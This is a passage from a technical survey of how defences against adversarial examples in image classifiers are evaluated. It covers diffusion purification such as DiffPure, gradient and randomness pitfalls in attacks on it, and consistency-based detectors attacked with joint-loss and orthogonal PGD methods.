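Accurate gradients can matter more at larger perturbation budgets. In tests of *DRIFT* (2025), a more recent random defence, raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, so 20 draws may not have been enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that perturbations made under different random draws of a diffusion model had an average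 correlation of only 0.08, and concluded that EOT on diffusion models works more like a transfer attack between draws than like a true gradient.

If a tester raises ε but keeps the number of draws fixed, the attack may therefore fall further short of the best possible attack as ε grows, which would make the defence look better than it is at high ε. To apply Sharma and Chen's rule to a random defence, the tester has to raise the number of draws and steps at the chosen distortion until accuracy stops falling.

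## Diffusion purification

BaRT and similar defences alter an image so heavily that the network has to be retrained on altered images. Purification tries to avoid this by having a generative model redraw the image before classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Its defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model and passes the result to a classifier, which needs no retraining. The defender does not have to know which attack to expect.

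### Adding noise and removing it

Let x be the input, with colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. DiffPure first computes a noisy version

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every colour value. The defender chooses the time t*, between 0 and 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The diffusion model then works back from t* to 0 in small steps. At each step it estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable, moves the image slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise. Two runs on the same input therefore give two different images.

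For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1, or 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. On the model's colour scale of −1 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.063, of which 0.059 remains. The noise's standard deviation is more than five times this remaining change.

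Nie and colleagues proved that noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images become harder to tell apart as t* grows, but their theorem does not establish how similar they are at t* = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes all of them by the full budget produces a pattern with an L2 norm of about 3.3 after the rescaling. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along the direction of that pattern. It hides the change in each pixel, but a network that combines information from the whole image could still detect the pattern easily. DiffPure therefore works only if the diffusion model treats the attacker's pattern as noise, and an attacker can search for patterns that the model keeps.

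Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image's content. As t* rose, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 draws of the noise, on 512 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. DiffPure's lead was much larger against attacks not used in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks kept 19.2% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 1, compared with 70.9% for DiffPure. Under an attack that bends the image slightly, the network kept 4.8% and DiffPure kept 55.0%.

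When they replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They suggested that randomness made the defence more robust, but the result was a warning sign that randomness may also have made the defence harder to test.

### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

Attacking DiffPure directly requires the derivative of the classifier's loss through every denoising step. Standard software stores each step's intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons general attacks had failed against diffusion purifiers.

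Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs the same memory for any number of steps. It recovers the intermediate images by solving the denoising equation backwards from the final image, rather than storing them. The gradient is only as accurate as this solution. Denoising tends to pull neighbouring images together, so running it backwards pushes them apart and can magnify small numerical errors.

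Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, perhaps five instead of 100. The attacker computes the exact gradient through these steps, though for a purifier slightly different from the one being attacked.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the actual purifier. The attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step. During the backward pass, the software recomputes one step, differentiates it, multiplies the result into the running gradient and discards the intermediate values before moving to the next step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used this method on DiffPure. In a comparison on a related purifier, it roughly doubled the computing time but kept memory use constant.

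These are DiffPure's accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier architecture, one purification per image and gradients averaged over noise draws:

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Tested by | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity function (BPDA) | BPDA | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| Adjoint | PGD | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
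| Surrogate | AutoAttack | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| Surrogate | PGD | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Exact | PGD | Du and colleagues | 43.53% |

The budget is the same in every row, but the measured accuracy falls by nearly half. Most of the fall came when Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient, and exact gradients accounted for less of it. Du and colleagues ran both the surrogate and exact attacks on their 510 images. The surrogate attack left 50.39% accuracy and took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 minutes for the exact attack. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients and measured 45.83% accuracy on a larger classifier, for which Lee and Kim had reported 51.13%.

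On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 24% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 33% with a WideResNet-50-2, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each new figure could be off by eight or nine points.

### Weaknesses that poor gradients hid

A weak test can also lead designers to make a defence worse. GDMP is a purifier that pulls the image back towards the input while denoising it, so that the subject stays recognisable. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two measures of closeness to the input, squared error and the structural similarity score SSIM:

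| Guidance towards the input | No attack | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

A designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen SSIM guidance, which raised accuracy on unaltered images by six points and seemed to barely reduce accuracy under attack. The better attack shows that SSIM guidance removed most of the protection, probably because the input contains the attacker's changes and guidance towards it restores some of them.

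Even an exact gradient can be useless. Du and colleagues also tested the purifier from *Stochastic Security*, which Hill had helped to design. It has no diffusion model. A network assigns each image an energy U, which is low for natural-looking images, and the purifier takes 1,500 steps of the form

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

where η is the step size and z is fresh noise. The derivative of one step is I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(x), where I is the identity and ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used an activation function made of two straight lines, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of every step is then the identity, and an exact-gradient attack does the same as BPDA.

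Du and colleagues therefore trained a version of the energy network with a smooth activation function. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this version kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA, close to the 54.90% reported for the original defence, but 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. They did not break the original network this way, but an attacker could try using the smooth one as a substitute.

### One run and repeated runs

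DiffPure can classify the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so its measured accuracy depends on how the tester scores repeated runs. Suppose two defences each classify 80% of attacked images correctly in a single run. Defence A fails on every image in 20% of runs, while defence B always fails on the same fifth of the images and never on the others.

| Defence | Correct in one run | Correct in all ten runs | Correct by majority vote over many runs |
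| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 11% | nearly 100% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first column applies to an attacker who gets one try. The second applies to an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as at a login screen. The third applies to a defender who can purify every input many times.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that diffusion purifiers partly resemble defence A. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 46.3% of the attacked images failed in some of DiffPure's runs but not in others. They calculated that a single run overstates robustness over ten tries by 17.9 percentage points. These are their results for DiffPure at the smaller budget of 4/255:

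| Attack | Average over runs | Correct in every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| PGD | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

The method of counting affects the result here more than the choice of attack does. It also affects unaltered images, nearly a quarter of which fail at least once over repeated runs. The accuracy of 35.16% under attack over repeated runs should therefore be compared with 76.56%, the accuracy on unaltered images counted the same way.

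In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used the same worst-case measure and corrected several faults in earlier gradient code. One widely used library rounds the time values, so some attacks had computed the denoising network's gradients at slightly different times from those used in the forward pass. Other attacks had averaged over too few noise draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on CIFAR-10. With these corrections, worst-case accuracy fell below 17.19%.

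As they describe the measure, the tester repeats the purification at each step of the attack. If a failure at any step counts, an attack with 100 steps and ten runs per step gets 1,000 chances to make each image fail. An image that fails in 1% of runs would almost certainly count as broken, even if the attack had no effect. A fair baseline would run unaltered images through the purification the same number of times.

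Du and colleagues found a related problem in the published results for DiffAttack, which reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When they purified the finished adversarial images again, accuracy was 55.49% in one run and 61.57% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs. They warn that an attack can look too strong if the tester counts the first random misclassification as a successful attack. When they repeatedly tested their own attack on the same 60 images, one-run accuracy varied between 48% and 58%, so a single run is also a noisy measure on a small sample.

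Averaging or voting over repeated runs helps the defender only if most attacked images are misclassified in fewer than half of the runs. In the tests by Du and colleagues, averaging over 50 runs raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Under the stronger L∞ attack at 8/255, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.53% to 41.76%. Kassis and colleagues also found that majority voting gave DiffPure a partial gain against norm-bounded attacks.

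### Why averaging gradients can fail

EOT works well if the same change to the image fools the classifier under most noise draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often violate this condition. Suppose the classifier is fooled on half the draws if the attacker moves the image one unit in some direction, and on the other half if the attacker moves it one unit in the opposite direction. At the original image, the gradients from the two halves cancel, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the classifier is not fooled on any draw. An attacker who ignored one half of the draws would succeed in 50% of runs.

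DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of draws with a shared weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it sends the combined gradient back through only one representative draw. In the table above, it improved on PGD by about three points on average and six in the worst case.

In tests by Kassis and colleagues with corrected gradients, attacks using the special methods of DiffHammer and DiffAttack were weaker than ordinary attacks. They argue that an ordinary attack already exploits the diffusion model's own errors, because the gradient passes through the model, and that extra objectives interfere with this. Their proof largely restates how the gradient passes through the diffusion model, so the experiments are the better evidence.

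### Tests with the noise fixed

A tester can remove the randomness by fixing the random seed, so that the attacker knows which noise the purifier will use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* does this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD left 71.9% accuracy when the noise was random, and EOT reduced this to 59.3%. With the noise fixed, accuracy fell to 23.7%. According to the same paper, the fixed-noise test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) left 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, but that test used BPDA, so a better gradient might lower it further.

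The paper attributes the gap between random and fixed noise to gradient masking. That explanation probably overstates what an attacker can achieve, because a real attacker does not know the noise in advance. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely noise draws. One perturbation fools the classifier under the first draw, another fools it under the second, and none works under both. If the noise is fixed, the tester picks the matching perturbation and measures 0% accuracy. If the noise is drawn afresh, no perturbation can succeed more than half the time, even with perfect gradients.

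The best possible attack on fresh noise can therefore never beat the best possible attack on known noise. The 42% to 44% that Du and colleagues measured is an upper estimate of DiffPure's true accuracy against one try at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The fixed-noise results of 17% to 24% suggest roughly how low that accuracy could be, but they are not a firm lower limit because those attacks may also be imperfect and the purifiers differed in detail.

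This kind of protection disappears if the attacker can try again. In the example with two draws, an attacker who submits the same image ten times succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

### What the purifier does to a small change

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that DiffPure increased the average L2 distance between adversarial CIFAR-10 images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64, which contradicts the usual explanation that it moves adversarial images back towards the originals. Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise.

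The paper then held the noise fixed and compared the purified versions of a clean image and a slightly altered one. Their distance shrank to a fraction of what it had been before purification. With f as the purifier for one fixed noise draw and η as a small change, this fraction is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Adding more noise made the fraction smaller and the fixed-noise accuracy higher:

| Noise levels | Fraction of the change that remains | Accuracy at 8/255 |
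| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At 100 noise levels, a change of 8 steps out of 255 shrinks to the equivalent of about 1.8 steps before it reaches the classifier. The paper measured how large a change the undefended classifier could withstand and used this to predict the purifier's accuracy. The predicted accuracy was 26.0% and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a deterministic sampler, the prediction was 10.6% and the measurement was 10.9%. This suggests that, once the attacker knows the noise, purification protects the classifier about as much as cutting the attacker's budget to a quarter would.

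The fractions are averages over random changes. According to the paper's analysis, purification shrinks unnatural-looking changes much more than changes that lead to another plausible image, so an attacker should concentrate on the latter.

This uneven shrinking also helps explain why BPDA does so badly against diffusion purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attribute this weakness to BPDA's assumption that the purifier behaves like the identity function. That assumption is reasonable for 5-bit rounding, but a diffusion purifier redraws the image and removes most small changes. BPDA therefore uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that never reach the classifier. High accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust, even when the tester also uses EOT.

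### Realistic reconstructions

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that some purifiers resist attack for reasons other than bad gradients. They studied neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Some are designed only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original, while others are also designed for realism, meaning that rebuilt images should be statistically indistinguishable from natural ones. If a realistic network discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, it generates a plausible new one, which may cover up the attacker's changes.

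These networks are deterministic and have usable gradients, so the problems of noise and memory do not arise. Räber and colleagues attacked them with white-box PGD, and with BPDA using either the identity function or a trained network as the stand-in. They also tried to make the compression fail and, for networks with adjustable realism, took gradients at a different realism setting. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the best attack on each defence. Each cell lists accuracy at low realism, then at high realism.

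| Budget | Hyperprior, HiFiC | MRIC | CRDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 0.98%, 11.83% | 26.68%, 39.00% | 16.30%, 34.50% |
| 8/255 | 0.02%, 6.65% | 12.20%, 21.10% | 8.60%, 21.18% |
| 16/255 | 0.00%, 1.80% | 2.90%, 6.40% | 4.10%, 7.98% |

The realistic version did better in every comparison. MRIC and CRDR let the user adjust realism within one network, so differences in architecture cannot explain their results. This is good evidence that realism makes these attacks harder.

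It is weaker evidence that the defences are robust. The attacks ran for only ten steps by default, and MRIC faced only PGD. If realistic networks only slow an attack down, more steps would narrow the gap. At 16/255, all the realistic versions fell below 8%, and with a vision transformer as the classifier instead, CRDR's advantage at that budget almost vanished (2.46% against 2.16%).

The evidence from diffusion purifiers, which Räber and colleagues did not test, is less favourable to their theory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* compared several purifiers using FID, a common measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Purifiers with better FID were not consistently more robust. How much a purifier shrinks small changes predicted its robustness much better. Realistic compression networks may also shrink changes more than unrealistic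 ones do, and a similar measurement could check this.

### Newer purifiers and borrowed gradients

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, using less noise in the early rounds, and averages ten runs. It kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points more than DiffPure under the same type of attack. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure and did not design a new attack for it.

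Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so an attacker can influence the output only through that guidance. Kassis and colleagues report that no earlier attack code had computed gradients through it.

Designers can also deliberately block gradients by using components that have no derivative. This does not stop an attacker who takes gradients from another purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used PGD and EOT to attack a fast, differentiable diffusion purifier, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. These included a mean filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure and two diffusion purifiers from 2025, DCDefense and SSNI. The attacker had no gradients or feedback from the targets, yet the images caused misclassifications 80.4% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255.

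That average includes old filters that offer little protection, and all the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew. The attack was also untargeted, and most attacks almost never produced a label the attacker had chosen at this budget. Images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones, so the attacker needs a good substitute. Designers should still test a new purifier with such a transfer attack before they treat a missing gradient as protection.

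### Comparison with adversarial training

In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network of the same type as DiffPure's classifier kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. DiffPure kept 43.53% when the attack used exact gradients, which is far better than no defence but more than 20 points below the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.11%, while Du and colleagues measured 24% for DiffPure with the same architecture. DiffPure is still more accurate on unaltered ImageNet images.

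In Lee and Kim's test, placing a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noise levels, and to 52.97% with twice the noise. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from combining DiffPure with such a network, but they measured it with adjoint gradients.

Kassis and colleagues also designed smooth perturbations that alter many neighbouring pixels together, because noise tends to mask isolated changes. These reduced accuracy to about 0%, even with majority voting. The attack limits perceptual distance instead of the largest change to a pixel, so this result does not measure DiffPure's robustness at 8/255, but it shows that judging the defence by that budget alone is risky.

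The strongest remaining argument for DiffPure is that it does not depend on knowing the attack in advance. In the original tests, it far outperformed networks trained against a different attack from the one tested, perhaps by too much for better gradients to remove the lead entirely. But those results also relied on adjoint gradients, and the tests would need to be repeated with exact gradients to show how much of the lead is real.

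## Detectors that compare predictions across transformed inputs, 2021 to 2026

A consistency detector keeps the original prediction, unlike a purifier, and checks it against predictions for slightly altered copies of the input, as feature squeezing does. Its designers expect predictions to be less stable for adversarial examples than for ordinary images under changes that preserve the subject, such as a faint blur. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) traces this idea from bit-depth reduction and smoothing to BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with randomly altered versions of itself.

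### When instability reveals an attack

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derived a condition for when an alteration can change a label. Suppose the top class leads by γ logits and the alteration changes the logits by a vector Δ. The label can change only if the fall in the top class's logit and the rise in another class's logit together cover the lead:

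γ ≤ |Δ_top| + max over j ≠ top of |Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If the top logit leads the runner-up by γ = 4, and a blur lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 2, the lead shrinks by Δ = 3 and the label stays the same. The network's original output already gives γ, and on ordinary images with the same γ, Δ was about as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones. A consistency check therefore added little, and in every family of networks tested it detected ordinary mistakes less well than the network's top probability did.

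An attack inflates the wrong class's lead, which makes confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh tested this with their Decision Consistency Framework (DCF), which makes six copies of an image using a 2° rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a mild blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of copies that keep the label, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability. A low score suggests an attack. For example, an image that keeps its label in five of six copies, with an average change of 0.1, scores (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.87.

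They ran a static PGD attack with ten steps on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. These are the AUCs for telling attacked images from unaltered ones, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| DCF consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

DCF became less accurate as the perturbation budget grew, probably because a prediction with a larger lead over the other classes is more likely to survive the six alterations, just as an attack with a larger κ is more likely to survive squeezing. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images, detected larger perturbations more easily.

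### Two goals and one weight

An attacker who knows the detector usually combines the two goals, a wrong label and an accepted image, in one loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with x′ within the distortion budget

An attack can target the classifier and the detector together by minimising L + λg, where L falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, g is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets the importance of evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) and He et al. (2017) attacked detectors with losses of this kind. Some papers weight the two terms by 1 − β and β instead, which is equivalent to setting λ = β/(1 − β).

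Using a single λ can miss an attack that works. Suppose the budget allows three altered images. L is the right class's lead over the wrong one. The classifier is wrong when L is negative, and the image passes the detector when g is negative. The last three columns give the combined loss.

| Image | L | g | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −6 | 4 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
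| B | −2 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −6 |
| C | 3 | −6 | 0 | −3 | −9 |

Only B fools both the classifier and the detector. With λ = 0.5, the attack selects A, which the detector catches. With λ = 2, it selects C, which the classifier labels correctly. A tester who tried only those two weights would conclude that the defence works. The attack selects B only when λ is between about 0.67 and 1.25, and that range can differ from image to image.

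B can fool both networks without having the lowest loss at any weight λ. If it had −1 in both columns, for example, it would still fool both, but A would have a lower loss than B for every λ below 1, and C would for every λ above 0.8.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem perturbation waste. The attack uses up its allowed perturbation on a goal it has already met while the other remains unmet. They add that λ has to suit both the start and the end of the search, which a single value may not do.

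### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid choosing a weight between the classifier loss L and the detector loss g by lowering only one of them at each step. The step lowers L if the classifier does not yet give the attacker's label, and g if it does. This method, which they call selective gradient descent, can stall if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes the previous one.

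Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When the attack is working on the classifier, it moves against

∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

For example, if two pixels have ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−2, 1), a step of (−3, −1) would lower L but raise g by about 5. The formula gives (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2), so the attack moves by (−1, −2) instead. This lowers L by about 5 and leaves g unchanged, provided the step is small enough for the gradients to stay accurate. When the attack targets the detector, L and g swap roles.

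The researchers attacked four detectors. The honeypot defence is the trapdoor detector that Carlini had partly broken, modified to compare randomly selected neurons. Dense Layer Analysis looks for unusual activations inside the network. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, or SID, is the closest to feature squeezing, since it compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that first applies a wavelet transform. SPAM examines differences between neighbouring pixels. Each attack targeted a random wrong label and succeeded on an image only if the classifier assigned that label and the image passed a detector set to reject 5% of legitimate images.

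| Detector | Original tests | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | – | 98.8% | 100% |

At ε = 0.031 (8/255), the orthogonal attack still succeeded against SID on 98.4% of images with the detector set to reject half of all legitimate images. The SPAM result applies more to the detector's features than to the published system, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the system's original classifier with a small neural network.

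Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. A tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have reported a success rate of 37.4%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier, using images optimised against the detector.

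### Set-ups of three tests from 2026

Joint losses with a fixed weight are still common. Kalita and Singh attacked DCF with one. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) attacked a detector that combines consistency with two other signals. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared two networks that process the same road scene. Each team tested its own detector.

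| | TriScore | DCF | Multi-task detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Driving scenes |
| L∞ budget | 4/255 | 4/255 and 8/255 | Not stated for this attack |
| Weights | λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | λ = 0, 1, 5 | Several β, including 0.995 |
| Iterations | 40 | 20 | Not stated for this attack |
| Restarts | None | None reported | None reported |
| Errors and evasion counted together | Yes | No | No |

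### TriScore

TriScore works with a trained classifier without retraining it, and combines three signals. The first summarises how unusual the logits are, and the second estimates how close the prediction is to changing. The third measures consistency by comparing the predicted probabilities for the image with those for its mirror image and for a slightly cropped copy. TriScore gives the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image.

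The detector's average AUC under ten static attacks was between 0.62 and 0.72 on four networks. That was the best result among the 16 detectors Gursoy and Mansard compared, but it is low for a detector. They claim robustness only against attackers who do not take the detector into account.

Their adaptive attack used 2,000 images per network. These are the shares of images that the classifier mislabelled and TriScore accepted, with the threshold set to reject 5% of legitimate images:

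| Network | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best λ for each network, the attack succeeded on 85% to 99% of the images that the classifier originally got right. A tester who tried only λ = 4 would have reported 15% to 24%. On three of the four networks, the attack with λ = 2 also did worse than the static attack. An attacker can always ignore the detector, so this result would have been a sign that the weight was wrong.

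The sharp drop between λ = 1 and λ = 2 probably comes from how the attack combines its gradients. Gursoy and Mansard scale each gradient to length 1 before applying λ. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step changes L in proportion to −(1 − λ) and g in proportion to −(λ − 1), so the attack moves towards a wrong label when λ is below 1 and strengthens the right one when λ is above 1. This calculation is approximate because the attack then uses only the sign of the combined gradient for each colour value.

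Stronger attacks remain untried. The researchers ran the search once for each weight λ, without restarts, and reported the best single λ for each network instead of the best result for each image. At the best λ, the classifier was wrong on at least 99.7% of attacked images, so nearly all the failed attacks were on images that TriScore caught. An orthogonal attack could use more of its budget on those images. TriScore already fails on most images, and a stronger attack could only raise the attack success rates.

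### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack maximises

CE(x′, y) − λ · average over the six copies of [ CE(copy, current label of x′) + change in top probability ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss and y is the right label. The first term pushes the image away from the right label, and the second makes the copies agree with whatever label the network currently gives the image. The researchers attacked four networks and reported the share of images whose label changed separately from DCF's AUC:

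| λ | Label changed, 4/255 | AUC, 4/255 | Label changed, 8/255 | AUC, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

The AUC of 0.09 mostly reflects harmless images, because only 6% of the images in that set had a new label. The attack had made the rest unusually stable, and the detector is right to accept them. An attack succeeds only when an image changes label and passes the detector, so with λ = 5 the success rate can't exceed 6% at 4/255 or 9% at 8/255. With λ = 1 at 8/255, it could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the label-change rate of 86% and the AUC of 0.67 alone.

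Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the classifier or stay consistent but rarely both. The wording of the loss may explain much of that trade-off. At the start of the search, the current label is the right one, so the second term rewards copies that keep the right label. The copies look almost the same as the image, so their cross-entropy is close to the image's own. If we ignore the change in top probability, the objective is then roughly

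(1 − λ) · CE(x′, y)

With λ = 1, the two terms nearly cancel, and with λ = 5, the attack begins by making the correct label harder to change. Once the label has changed, the terms no longer conflict, because both push towards the wrong label.

An attacker could avoid the conflict by choosing a wrong label in advance and pushing the image and all six copies towards it. Another option is selective gradient descent, which would optimise for the wrong label first and for consistency afterwards. Kalita and Singh tested neither attack, nor did they test any λ between 0 and 1, the range where the attack on TriScore did best. They acknowledge that stronger or differently weighted attacks may break the trade-off, and they do not claim adversarial robustness.

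### Two networks looking at one scene

Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of an object detector, which draws boxes around cars, people and signs, and a segmentation network, which outlines them. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two networks' shares of matched detections. If the networks find ten and eight objects and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score raises an alarm.

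The static test used 1,000 driving images and PGD with 40 iterations at 16/255 against one network at a time. The best pairs of networks reached an AUC of 0.999. Unlike DCF, this detector did better as the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 16/255. Larger perturbations made both networks detect objects that were not there, but in different places and with different labels.

The adaptive attack combines two losses, one for damaging both networks' outputs and one for making them agree. It weights agreement by β and damage by 1 − β, so at β = 0.995 the weight on agreement is 199 times larger. The losses are on different scales, so this ratio overstates how much the attack favours agreement. Chen and colleagues report that the AUC fell as β rose but was still 0.95 at β = 0.995.

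Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector is effective against this attack. However, the attack's loss compares the two networks' candidate detections before a step that discards overlapping boxes, while the detector scores the final lists. They acknowledge that the loss could be improved, and an attack that targeted the final matches more closely might do better.

The paper reports average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, separately for each network. In one comparison, the adaptive attack cut average precision from 29.8 to 1.2 for the object detector and from 19.8 to 2.7 for the segmentation network. The average consistency score fell from 0.91 to 0.52. The paper does not count how many images had seriously wrong detections and also passed.

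An attacker may not need to do such heavy damage. Suppose both networks correctly find the same ten objects, and the attacker then hides one pedestrian from the object detector only. All nine of its remaining detections still match, as do nine of the segmentation network's ten, so the score is 0.95, above the average for unaltered images. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both networks, the score is 1. Hiding an object from only one network lowers the score more when the scene has few objects. In a road test with a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector, the segmentation network still detected the sign and the system raised an alarm. The published attacks increase the total error, so their results do not show how well the system would catch a single hidden object in a busy street.

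### Turning a detector into a classifier

Even without a better attack, a tester can check whether a detection claim is plausible. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks of half the size.

A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives the right label. The new classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

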